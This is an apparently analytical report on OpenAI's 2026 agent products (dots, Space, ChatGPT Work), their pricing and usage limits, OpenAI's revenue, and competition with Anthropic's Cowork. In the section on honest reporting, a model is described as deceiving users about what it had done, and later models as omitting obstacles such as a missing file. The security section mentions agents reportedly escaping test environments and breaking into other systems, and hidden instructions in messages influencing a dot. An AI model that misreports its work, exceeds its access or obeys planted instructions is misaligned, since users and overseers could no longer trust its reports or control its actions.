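The number of agent users doubled in less than two months over the summer and doubled again by October. 鲍, in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, credits ChatGPT Work with the jump in July. It surely helped, but OpenAI released the new models on the same day and loosened its usage limits soon afterwards, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Existing users were also doing more. 董 reported that Sam Altman said on 14 July that use of the agents had grown 2.5 times in a week, which is faster than the number of users grew.

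Between late July and the end of September, ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users, while Work and Codex gained about 25 million. Even if all the new agent users were also new to ChatGPT, about 175 million new ChatGPT users did not use an agent.

In early November Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, gave figures for other uses of ChatGPT, IT之家 reported. About 250 million people a week were dictating to ChatGPT or talking with it, roughly six times as many as used its agents in October. ChatGPT was handling about a fifth as many searches as Google, counting any question that made it look something up on the web. In these uses, people are mostly asking for something and getting an answer.

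Fry said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in the previous 60 days, or about 100 million a month. But OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion on 29 September, and it was still reporting "over 1.2 billion" at the start of December. Either growth slowed in the autumn or OpenAI was waiting to reach the next round number before updating the figure.

The December announcement also included better news for OpenAI's plan. More than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. In February, OpenAI had counted more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If the December figure covers both groups, the share of users who pay has risen from about 6.6% to at least 8%. DoNews does not say how many subscribers pay because of agents rather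 than for other features, such as more pictures or longer conversations.

Agents also look more popular when compared with paying customers alone. If everyone who used Work or Codex in October paid, they would equal up to 40% of December's paying customers. The real share is lower because people can use both for free on the desktop. By comparison, ChatGPT agent reached only about 11% of paying subscribers in its best week.

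The Next Web points out that the total includes people who pay nothing and does not show how much work each person hands over. Like the earlier Codex figures, it also does not show how many people come back. The number of businesses using OpenAI's products rose from 2 million in June to 2.5 million in September, which suggests employers were interested, but that figure also covers all of OpenAI's products.

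The combined count also doesn't show how many people use agents for office work, which is what ChatGPT Work is for. In June, about a quarter of Codex's users mainly did something other than software development. At that share, about 10 million of October's 40 million users would be non-developers. Among Codex's new users in June, the share was closer to half. If half of everyone who joined after that was a non-developer, the total would be about 19 million. This range of 10 to 19 million would be 0.8% to 1.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

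## Dots and Space: always-on agents and shared documents

The garden-centre manager who uses ChatGPT Work has to think of a job or set up a schedule before the agent can do anything. OpenAI introduced dots to try to remove that step, announcing them on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference. A dot is an always-on personal agent inside ChatGPT. It keeps one continuing conversation with its user, remembers past work and can message her first.

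At launch, each dot ran on the model GPT-6 Astra and had its own cloud computer. It could connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. People can write to a dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, or talk to it in a voice call. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that the dot keeps its context across these channels, so users don't have to explain a job again when they switch.

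ChatGPT Work already had plugins, scheduled tasks and the ability to run on OpenAI's servers. Dots mainly added a lasting conversation and unprompted help. Together, these features come close to the personal agent that Thibault Sottiaux promised in June. The last part of his promise, use in the car, came in December, when OpenAI made dots available through Apple CarPlay, as oaoage's *dots* (2026) reports.

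### One request to a dot

Suppose the manager is on a train and remembers that the lease on her York shop ends in March. She writes to her dot from her phone, asking what it would cost to renew and what similar shops nearby pay. She also asks it to add a page about the renewal to Friday's slide deck.

Her message is part of a conversation that has been going on for weeks, so the dot does not need to ask which deck she means. It uses plugins to find the lease in Google Drive and the landlord's recent emails. It looks up the other rents on property websites, using the browser on its cloud computer, which keeps running after she puts her phone away.

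The dot can hand most of the job to another agent by starting a separate ChatGPT Work thread, with instructions to compare the rents in a spreadsheet and make the slide. If she had asked for a small program, such as a rent calculator for the company's website, it could have started a Codex thread instead. The dot then checks the work and can return the spreadsheet to the thread for correction if, for example, one column gives monthly rents and another gives yearly rents.

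She sees none of this unless she opens the other thread. In the original conversation, the dot tells her the page is ready and asks if it can email the landlord about a detail in the lease. She says yes, and the dot sends the email.

Shipper, who tested dots for a few days before the launch, worked this way with a dot he had named Boo. He talked to Boo, and Boo ran his ChatGPT threads, read his email and used Slack. With this setup, users don't have to choose between Chat, Work and Codex, as OpenAI's app still required in July. But the dot can misunderstand a request before passing it to the agent that does the work.

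### Help that nobody asked for

When a dot has no assigned work, it looks through its user's connected apps for something useful to do. According to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), OpenAI calls this "proactive research" and limits the dot to read-only tools for it. Reynar quotes two of OpenAI's examples. An early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it. Inside OpenAI, dots start investigating when somebody reports a bug in Slack.

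OpenAI's 2 December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, adds examples from home life. A dot might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. It might also see that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and, with the user's approval, start a refund request. *OpenAI Dots* (Schock, 2026) also mentions a daily briefing and a check on promises the user has made.

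ChatGPT agent failed in 2025 because people didn't know what to ask it for. Dots are OpenAI's best answer to that problem so far. A menu of example prompts has to suit everybody, but a dot can base its suggestions on the user's own bills and emails, so the user only has to recognise a good idea.

The dot has to be selective, though. Suppose the garden-centre manager receives 100 messages in a day and two need her attention. If the dot flags both, plus 5% of the other 98 by mistake, she gets about seven alerts, five of them useless. If it wrongly flags only 1%, she gets about three alerts, one of them useless. She will probably mute a dot whose alerts are mostly useless, even if it never misses anything important.

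Reynar instead objects that a personal agent works for one person. If a supplier emails a new renewal date for a contract, the dot can tell the recipient, but other people may need to act on the change. His company sells workplace automation, so he has a reason to stress this gap, but the gap is real. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, has a section on "specialist dots" for whole organisations, including a version for Microsoft's Agent 365. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to let one person run several dots.

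### Space and its document tools

OpenAI also introduced Space on the same day, a shared file store inside ChatGPT where people and their agents can work together. It is similar to Google Drive and includes OpenAI's own programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Telecompaper's *OpenAI introduces dot personal agents, ChatGPT collaboration tools at developers day* describes Space as a collaboration platform.

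The garden-centre manager could keep the directors' deck in Space, where her accountant can correct a figure and the York shop manager can add a photograph. If she thinks the slide about rent is too crowded, she can tag her dot on that slide and tell it to cut the text by half, without going back to the chat, describing the slide and waiting for a new file.

Shipper wrote his review of the DevDay products in Space. He found it a good replacement for his old document editor and liked not having to switch windows between ChatGPT and his draft. He said a dot can do anything in a Space document that a person can, and that it works much faster there than in Google Docs, where the edits it makes through its browser "practically crawl in".

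The difference in speed comes from how the agent edits the text. In a browser, it has to click and type on the page, as Operator did. OpenAI controls both the agent and Space, so it can let the agent change the document directly.

Agents sometimes damage the documents they edit, and direct editing lets them do it faster. In a shared file, the accountant also may not know which of her figures someone else's dot has changed.

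Shipper says Space is meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion, a popular program for notes and shared documents. OpenAI is therefore trying to take users from Word even as it wants dots to work in Microsoft's Teams and Agent 365. It also needs whole teams to switch, since one person gains little from Space if her colleagues keep their shared documents in Google Drive. Shipper's review shows that Space suits a writer working with an agent, which is much easier to achieve than getting a whole team to move.

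### What the first testers found

Newton had used a dot for only a couple of hours before he wrote *OpenAI connects the Dots* (2026), a column for the technology newsletter Platformer. He named the dot Kicker and gave it real work while he wrote. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with another commitment, drafted an email to his lawyer about a holiday policy and answered his bookkeeper's questions.

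The hardest job was a form from an insurance broker, who wanted to know details such as how many floors Newton's new office building had and whether it had fire sprinklers. Kicker found the lease, searched city websites, went through budget documents and asked Newton follow-up questions. It answered all but two of the broker's questions. When Newton asked what else they should do, Kicker used the transcript of a team meeting to draft an agenda for the next one, prepared notes for a panel he was chairing and, with his permission, emailed his speaking agent about a possible clash in November.

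Newton was more impressed by dots than by the other personal agents he had tried. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but that connection does not explain his praise for OpenAI.

Shipper used his dot for longer and had more trouble with it, but it was very useful when it worked. It sorted his Slack requests and emails so he could deal with them without opening his inbox. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time would clash with a meeting request in Slack that he had not yet read. A chatbot could not have warned him, because he would have had to mention the request, which he didn't know about.

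But he often had problems with permissions and lost messages, and the dot frequently couldn't connect to the browser in the ChatGPT app. He and Boo also got confused about whether the work was supposed to happen on the dot's own computer, in the browser attached to the main conversation or in a separate thread the dot had started. He thought the version he tested was too buggy to recommend and advised most people to wait a week or two.

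The two reviews are easy to reconcile. Newton used his dot in one sitting, mostly for drafting and research, while Shipper used his to run other threads, which involves more connections that can fail. Faults such as dropped messages also take time to appear. Neither man counted successes and failures, so their reviews are weak evidence of how often a dot gets a job right.

Despite his frustration, Shipper said going to his dot instead of starting new Codex threads had become a habit. Voorhees writes in *OpenAI’s Dots* that he used his dot "more and more" in the days after DevDay. This is encouraging for OpenAI, given that most of ChatGPT agent's users gave up on it within months. But all three men write about technology for a living and have plenty of email, drafts and appointments to hand over. A dot would have much less to do for someone who gets little email.

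### Is chat dead if people run agents by chatting?

A dot is a conversation that sits just below the new-chat button in the ChatGPT sidebar. Its user asks questions, gives orders, changes her mind and approves actions by writing or talking to it. The senior employee who told the Financial Times in June that "Chat is dead" was not speaking for OpenAI, and dots suggest the remark was wrong if it meant people would stop chatting.

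Newton thought the single running chat was one of the best things about the design. Town, another agent he had used, opened a new chat for every request, but with a dot he could always see where he had left off. He compared it to messaging a colleague, doing some work, and then messaging again. Conversation suits this kind of delegation because people rarely know everything they want at the start. Kicker, for example, could not have finished the insurance form without asking Newton questions.

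On the opposing reading, the employee was right about what matters. A chatbot's whole product is in the conversation, because the reply is the answer the user asked for. With a dot, the conversation contains the request and a short report, while the work happens on a cloud computer, in other threads and in shared documents. The user still chats, but now pays OpenAI mainly for the work done outside the chat. The garden-centre manager might exchange four messages with her dot about the York lease and receive a spreadsheet that took an hour to make. The dot can also begin work before she has typed anything.

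Both readings fit the facts, and the disagreement is partly about what "chat" means. Although a dot is not a chatbot, chat has become more important as a way to tell a computer what to do, because people can now use one conversation to control work that used to require several apps.

But a conversation is much worse for keeping track of work. If a dot is watching three websites, waiting for two replies and running a Codex thread, the messages about each job soon get mixed up. Shipper, for example, was confused about where his dot was working. oaoage reports that by December OpenAI had added a screen that lists what a dot is watching and doing, where users can check results and delete tasks. People also give instructions outside the main conversation when they tag a dot in a Space document. Chat therefore seems likely to remain the usual way to give instructions, with lists and documents for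 following the work.

### Can a dot report honestly on its own work?

A user who doesn't watch the work has to rely on the agent's reports about it. On 28 September, the day before DevDay, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason, Newton writes, was that the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* called the decision a delay, while Newton wrote that OpenAI had "scrapped" the model. Newton's word looks more accurate, because OpenAI's next Astra model was GPT-6.2, in November. At DevDay, Sam Altman and other executives made a point of assuring reporters that dots would use the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considered much better aligned, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended.

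OpenAI deserves credit for finding the fault and holding the model back just before a big launch. The decision also shows that a more capable model can be less truthful, so OpenAI cannot count on the problem going away as its models improve.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the November models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These omissions matter for dots, and OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced them.

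An omission can do as much damage as a false statement and is harder to notice. Suppose the file with York's sales is missing when the agent prepares the page about the lease. The manager will see the mistake at once if the agent writes that York sold nothing. But if it compares the rents, leaves out the sales and reports that the page is finished, she may take the page to the directors without realising that it doesn't show whether the shop can afford the rent.

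The added instructions worked, which suggests that the models can often recognise an obstacle and report it when told to. But the finding concerns Codex, so it does not show how reliably a dot will disclose problems in work it does by itself. When a dot hands a job to another thread, it also passes on that thread's account of the work. If the thread does not mention the missing file, the dot has to discover that the file is missing before it can tell her.

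She can partly protect herself by asking for evidence instead of a summary. For the York page, she might tell the dot to list every file it used and everything it looked for but could not find. This makes unreported gaps easier to spot, although she still has to compare the list with what she expected.

### Passwords, payments and private messages

The dots OpenAI showed at DevDay looked like colourful soft toys. Users could choose a hexagon in a beret or a heart in sunglasses. In *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*, Wright (2026) thought OpenAI wanted to make its technology seem friendlier after reports that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Newton found the style rather childish for a product that requested access to his bank account and credit card.

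A dot needs a lot of access to be useful. It learns its user's preferences, her way of thinking and the quality of work she expects, and it reads the apps she has connected. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* notes that dots work best with access to the user's email and calendar. Email and calendars also contain other people's information. The manager's dot can read whatever the York landlord sends her, though he has never agreed to let an AI agent read his messages.

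As in ChatGPT Work, the user must approve sensitive actions. The read-only tools keep a dot from deleting a file or sending an email during its background research, but it can still read a message with hidden instructions, which could influence what it suggests or does later.

In December OpenAI let dots sign in to websites and make payments, tasks that Operator had always handed back to the user. With approval, a dot can now sign in with passwords stored in 1Password or in ChatGPT's own password manager. It can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, where the user must approve each purchase separately. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that American Plus subscribers got Wallet the same day.

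Requiring the user to approve each purchase is sensible because it limits the damage from a single mistake to something the user has seen. It helps less when a dot describes the purchase misleadingly. If a dot asks the user to approve a £300 hotel booking without saying it is non-refundable, the user approves the payment without knowing the main risk.

Newton reasonably warns that giving an agent access to texts, emails and bank details "can go badly in all kinds of ways" and says people have good reason to wait. He was more willing to trust a dot because he would pay for it, whereas Meta planned to fund its free agent, Muse, by taking a share of users' purchases. A subscription gives OpenAI less reason to push people to buy things, but it doesn't make the agent more accurate or the stored data more secure.

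### From a few subscribers to Plus and Europe

Very few people could try a dot in September. OpenAI began with its expensive Pro and Business Premium plans and offered a trial version to large companies on its Enterprise plan. Altman told Ortiz that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. He also told reporters to expect a product "for billions of people someday".

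Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK also had to wait. OpenAI had left out the same countries when it introduced apps in ChatGPT a year earlier. The reason may be European privacy law, given how much a dot reads and remembers, but that is a guess. Computing power does not explain the delay, since European subscribers presumably need no more of it than American ones.

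On 2 December, after a wait of about nine weeks, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to customers in the European countries that had not yet had access. It also added the Business Standard plan and turned dots on by default for Enterprise customers. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, told Ortiz that more efficient models had made the wider release possible.

TechRadar reports that OpenAI made arrangements with companies including Tesco, John Lewis, OpenTable and the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket for the British launch. A British dot can, for example, check whether its owner would save money by switching energy supplier.

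The December announcement does not list the free plan or the cheap Go plan. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so more than nine in ten still cannot have a dot. They can try ChatGPT Work on a computer, but they have to come up with the tasks themselves.

The traveller in Manchester who wants three nights in Lisbon could now get a dot with a Plus subscription. The dot could watch fares for weeks, message her when a flight and hotel together cost less than £500, check the dates against her calendar and, with her approval, sign in to the airline's website. Wallet is available only in the United States, so she would still have to pay for the trip herself.

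## Usage limits and prices: how agent work is paid for

In June, OpenAI's executives expected agents to be worth more than chat. Agents have since helped raise the company's revenue, mainly from businesses. But at OpenAI's own prices, one long job can cost more than a hundred times as much as a chat reply. Whether the company makes money on the job depends largely on how the customer pays.

### What one long task costs

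ChatGPT Work runs the same loop as Codex, so when it works on the garden-centre manager's slide deck on June's sales, the model receives the whole conversation again at every step, from the May deck to the output of the latest command. Even if the hundredth step only moves a label on a chart, the model has to process everything from the first ninety-nine.

OpenAI reduces this cost by caching. It stores text the model has already processed and charges much less when the same text is sent again. OpenAI's price list for developers, *Flagship models*, gives GPT-6.2 Sol's prices per million tokens as $2 for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger model, costs four times as much for all three.

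To compare a chat reply with a long task on Sol, assume the following:

- For the chat reply, the model reads 2,000 new tokens (the question, earlier messages and OpenAI's instructions) and writes 1,000, including its hidden reasoning.
- The task takes 100 steps. The conversation starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 a step, of which the model writes 500 and the rest comes from files, web pages and commands.
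- Text counts as new input the first time the model reads it and as cached input every time after that.

| | One chat reply | One 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,000 tokens, $0.004 | 168,500 tokens, $0.337 |
| Cached input | None | 9,256,500 tokens, $0.926 |
| Output | 1,000 tokens, $0.010 | 50,000 tokens, $0.500 |
| Total | $0.014 | $1.763 |

The task costs about 126 times as much as the reply, and just over half of the task's cost is for rereading. Without caching, the task would cost $19.35. The cost rises faster than the number of steps because the agent has more to reread at each later step. With 150 steps, the task would cost $3.19, or 81% more.

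The token counts are guesses, but OpenAI has published figures to check them against. According to OpenAI's rate card for business customers, who pay in credits, a typical Codex task on Sol uses 2 to 15 credits. A million tokens of new input cost 50 credits on that card and $2 on its price list for developers, so a credit is worth about 4 cents and a typical task costs between 8 and 60 cents. The example uses 44 credits, which is well above that range but within the range for a typical PowerPoint task, 10 to 50 credits, although the PowerPoint figure probably reflects an older and more expensive model. The example also leaves out small fees, such as one cent for each web search.

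Because agents reread so much, their cost depends more on the price of cached input than on the prices of new input and output. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra for new input and output, but 60% cheaper for cached input. The cost of the 100-step task therefore fell by nearly half, from $13.44 to $7.05.

### Four ways to pay

People on the free plan pay nothing for chat or for a limited amount of agent work on a computer.

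Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a limited amount of use. In April the Plus plan cost $20. OpenAI also sold two versions of Pro, one at $100 with five times as much Codex use as Plus and one at $200 with 20 times as much, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026). The $200 plan therefore offered twice as much Codex use per dollar as the other two.

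The limits apply over different periods depending on the plan. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* lists a monthly allowance for the cheap Go plan, a weekly one for Pro, and both weekly and five-hour allowances for Plus. The five-hour limit stops a Plus subscriber from using a whole week's allowance in one afternoon.

A subscriber who uses up the plan's allowance can buy credits. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* explains that ChatGPT uses the allowance before any credits, and that credits expire after 12 months. Where automatic reload is available, a subscriber can have OpenAI top up the balance whenever it falls below a chosen minimum. With automatic reload on, the manager could run the sales deck every month without seeing a limit message, so it would be sensible to set the optional monthly cap on reloads.

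Large companies can sign contracts to pay by the token, and OpenAI bills them separately for new input, cached input and output, as in the example above. Fast mode doubles the price per token. For subscribers, it uses up the allowance 2.5 times as fast. In April OpenAI began selling teams Codex-only accounts with no fixed fee, but it stopped offering new ones on its Business plan on 24 June, according to OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026).

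OpenAI does not charge for automatic reviews of its agents' risky actions or count them towards a plan's limits. This is a good policy, because charging for a safety check would give people a reason to turn it off.

Agents' clearest advantage over chat is in charging for use. According to OpenAI's business rate card, Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 per developer per month, five to ten times the price of Plus. But for short questions, OpenAI charges business customers much more per token for chat than for agents. A chat message to one of the models that reason before answering costs a flat 10 credits, or about 40 cents, however short it is. At token prices, the chat reply in the rate card's example would cost 1.4 cents. A message about a long document would use far more tokens, which would narrow the gap. Messages to Instant, the quick model for everyday questions, are unlimited.

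### When a flat fee loses money

A subscription loses money when the work costs OpenAI more than the monthly fee. OpenAI does not publish its cost per token, so suppose it is half the list price. The 100-step task would then cost the company 88 cents on Sol and $3.53 on Astra, and each fee would cover this many tasks a month:

| Monthly fee | Tasks on GPT-6.2 Sol | Tasks on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
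| $20 | 22 | 5 |
| $200 | 226 | 56 |
| $500 | 567 | 141 |

If a Plus subscriber ran one such task every working day, it would cost OpenAI roughly the whole subscription fee on Sol and nearly four times the fee on Astra.

Flat fees can still cover costs if most subscribers run few tasks. Suppose that 90 out of 100 Plus subscribers run five of these tasks a month on Sol and the other ten run 100 each. OpenAI takes in $2,000 and spends about $1,280, so it makes money overall despite losing about $680 on the ten heavy users. With 20 heavy users instead of ten, it would spend about $2,115 and lose money overall.

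Heavy use under a flat fee is less of a problem with a chatbot because someone has to type every message. An agent can work for hours while its user sleeps, and people had been giving Codex much longer jobs. Usage limits therefore keep a flat fee affordable for OpenAI, and loosening them amounts to a price cut.

### The July surge and the resets

In the 48 hours after OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6, traffic reached about twice its previous peak, 董 reported. Thibault Sottiaux said on 12 July that his team had responded by making the models more efficient, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity. The team had also stopped the highest reasoning setting from starting so many extra agents.

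OpenAI also cut the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the larger window had caused unexpected charges. At the current price of GPT-6.2 Sol, rereading a full window costs 3.7 cents a step at the larger size and 2.7 cents at the smaller. Some users called the cut a disguised downgrade, while others praised Sottiaux for explaining it openly.

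OpenAI also temporarily lifted the five-hour limit for paying subscribers, even though it was short of capacity. The weekly allowance stayed the same, but subscribers could now use it all at once. In August OpenAI brought the five-hour limit back for Plus. 9to5Mac quotes Sottiaux as saying that the limit helped to "smoothen the load on our compute" and let the company keep the weekly allowance generous.

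OpenAI also kept giving subscribers free extra usage through resets, which restore their allowance to 100% before the scheduled date. Sottiaux announced resets on X, often without warning, to celebrate another million users or make up for a fault. Codex Resets, an independent website, had counted 35 by mid-July, or about one every nine days. Some resets took effect immediately, and subscribers could save others ("banked" resets) for later.

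In October Sottiaux challenged himself to deliver either an improvement or a reset every day for 28 days. He delivered a reset on six of the first 13 days, according to Codex Resets' *Tibo's 28-day Codex challenge*, which also let visitors vote on each day's news. About 90% of voters applauded the reset of 17 October, while only 10% applauded the addition of slides to Space the day before. People who visit a website about resets obviously care about limits, but they are also the kind of heavy users OpenAI wants to keep.

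A reset is worth most to the heaviest users. Someone who has used 10% of her weekly allowance gets 10% back, while someone who has used all of it gets a full week's allowance. Free resets are therefore a price cut that goes mostly to OpenAI's most expensive customers, and OpenAI can stop them at any time because the plan has not changed. OpenAI has also started selling instant resets to selected Plus and Pro subscribers, which will be harder if it keeps giving them away.

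### A $500 plan and one shared allowance

On 29 September, OpenAI introduced a $500 monthly plan with its highest usage allowance and reduced the allowance on the $200 plan without lowering its price. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, thought the company was pushing heavy users towards the new plan. This fits the prices in April, when the $200 plan gave subscribers twice as much usage per dollar as the cheaper plans.

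Subscribers on the $200 plan got a smaller allowance, but OpenAI removed their five-hour limit. Sottiaux also said that better models would let them do more with fewer tokens. His claim was plausible, because on the same day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said was nearly as capable as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Subscribers who switched to Sol could do more work than before despite the smaller allowance, but those who needed Astra would do less. Conversations with dots did not count towards the limits.

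OpenAI is also changing the limits for people who mostly chat, by combining the allowance for ChatGPT conversations with the one that Work and Codex already share and measuring both in tokens. The change starts in December for the Plus, Pro and Business plans, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Instant chat does not count towards the shared allowance. Under the separate allowances, a programmer who had used up her Codex allowance could still discuss her code with a reasoning model in chat.

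On 24 November, OpenAI began giving a small group of Pro subscribers a version of ChatGPT that combines Chat and Work. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, pointed out that the announcement did not mention the shared usage limits and that OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the new allowance. OpenAI expects most people to wait for a reset no more often than they do now. It also told TechCrunch that a small share of its heaviest users might reach their limits sooner, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter*.

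OpenAI's expectation is plausible for people who only chat. In the earlier example, one long task uses about as much as 126 short questions, which is nearly two weeks of use for someone who asks ten a day. The change is worse for someone who also uses Codex, because one big job could leave her with only Instant until the next reset.

Subscribers cannot easily check whether they are getting less usage for their money. In late November, OpenAI emailed Codex users to say it had been undercounting the usage from some GPT-6.2 requests and had corrected this. They would now reach their limits sooner at the same price, but the email gave no figures, according to Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*. Measuring in tokens is fairer than counting messages, because a short question no longer counts as much as a long report. But until OpenAI also states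 the allowance in tokens, subscribers can see only what share of it they have left.

### Advertising as a way to pay for chat

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people on the free plan without persuading them to subscribe. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reported that annualised ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after ads began, and came from tens of thousands of advertisers. That was about ten times the rate in March, but only about 2% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue a month later.

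ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users at the time, and roughly 900 million of them paid nothing. Advertising brought in about $1.10 a year for each free user, while a Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, more than 200 times as much.

At list prices, $1.10 would pay for about 80 chat replies like the one in the example, but not for a single 100-step task. If OpenAI's real costs are half the list price, the same $1.10 would cover about 160 replies or one task. Advertising could therefore eventually pay for much of ordinary chat, especially if it keeps growing quickly, but it is far from able to pay for agents. For now, OpenAI needs agent users to subscribe or their employers to pay.

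### Revenue, losses and the stock market listing

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the recovery to competitive new models, large price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

OpenAI also met its year-end target of getting half its revenue from businesses. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said in November that business revenue had doubled in a quarter while consumer revenue had grown by 20%, and that each now made up about half of the total, according to 孙. Her figures are consistent with each other. If business revenue started at 37.5% of the second quarter's $6.7 billion, doubling it and adding 20% to the rest gives about $5 billion each. The rising business share was good news for OpenAI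 because consumer revenue grew too.

A few days earlier, Greg Brockman had gone slightly further, saying that most of OpenAI's current revenue came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). He may have been describing November, while Friar was describing the quarter that ended in September.

This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI was right to expect more money from agents, but business revenue also includes sales of models to other software companies, and OpenAI does not publish a separate figure for agents. The consumer figures offer less support. The number of paying users rose by about 22 million in the quarter, or about 28%, to nearly 100 million. Consumer revenue grew more slowly, so there is no sign that the average subscriber was spending more. The comparison is rough because many of the new users joined partway through the quarter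 and some paying users may be on business accounts.

Higher revenue has not made OpenAI profitable. Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes some expenses, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The loss grew because spending rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.09 per dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

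The spending presumably includes training new models as well as running existing ones, so these losses do not show that agents are unprofitable. Anthropic, which relies more on business customers, reported an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the same quarter, so a company can sell a lot of agent work without losses on OpenAI's scale.

OpenAI has put off its stock market listing. In August, Friar told employees that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it is raising money privately and has completed the first $11 billion. It now wants at most $20 billion in total, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had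 hoped for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had expected.

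## Claude Code and Cowork: the competition with Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Work. Anthropic built Cowork from Claude Code, its agent for programmers, just as OpenAI later built ChatGPT Work from Codex. By the autumn of 2026 the two companies' agents did nearly the same things, and the companies were competing over usage limits, prices and staff.

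### From Claude Code to Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, two months before Codex. Like Codex, it began as a program for the terminal and works in the same kind of loop. The programmer whose shop overcharged customers who used vouchers could have given Claude Code the same job.

From December 2025, she could also have had Claude Code check the repair in a browser. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a Chrome extension that lets Claude test a web page and read the browser's error messages. After correcting the rounding, it could open the shop's website, use a voucher at checkout and see whether the price was right.

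According to 董, Anthropic developed Cowork because some people were using Claude Code for work unrelated to software. It came out on 12 January 2026 as a preview for Mac users on the Max plan, which starts at $100 a month according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) explains that a user gave Claude access to one folder. Claude then planned the job, worked on the files by itself and reported its progress to the user.

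Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* describes using Claude to review a folder of contracts from suppliers or customers. The user adds the company's playbook, which sets out the terms it normally accepts. Claude writes a memo on each contract, cites the clause for every departure from the playbook and marks anything the playbook does not cover. The citations let a lawyer check each reported problem in a minute or two, but she would still have to read the contract to find any that Claude missed.

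Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork in February and computer use in March, then fully released the product for Mac and Windows on 9 April. Scheduling was of limited use at first because the computer had to be awake with the app running, as TechRadar's *Claude Cowork can now handle all your recurring work tasks* notes. On 7 July, Anthropic began moving Cowork sessions to its own servers and offering them on the web and on phones. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work two days later.

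More than 90% of Cowork use was not software development, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. About half was business operations and content creation, such as reconciling a quarter's spending or building a slide deck for a client. The 90% figure is partly to be expected, since programmers have Claude Code. The announcement gives no user count to compare with the 40 million people a week who used Codex and ChatGPT Work in October.

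### Cowork and ChatGPT Work compared

Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork* describes the product as Claude Code's technology without the terminal. ChatGPT Work has the same relationship to Codex, so it is no surprise that their features are so similar:

| | Claude Cowork | ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the user's computer | Through the desktop app | Through the desktop app |
| Work with the computer switched off | Yes, on Anthropic's servers | Yes, on OpenAI's servers |
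| Connected tools | Connectors and plugins | Plugins |
| Programs without a connection | Computer use | Computer use |
| Scheduling | One-off and recurring tasks | One-off and recurring tasks, or when something happens in a connected app |
| Approvals | Questions reach the user's phone | Approval cards, with four levels of permission for connected apps |
| Price | Included in paid plans | Free on the desktop with limits; paid plans elsewhere |

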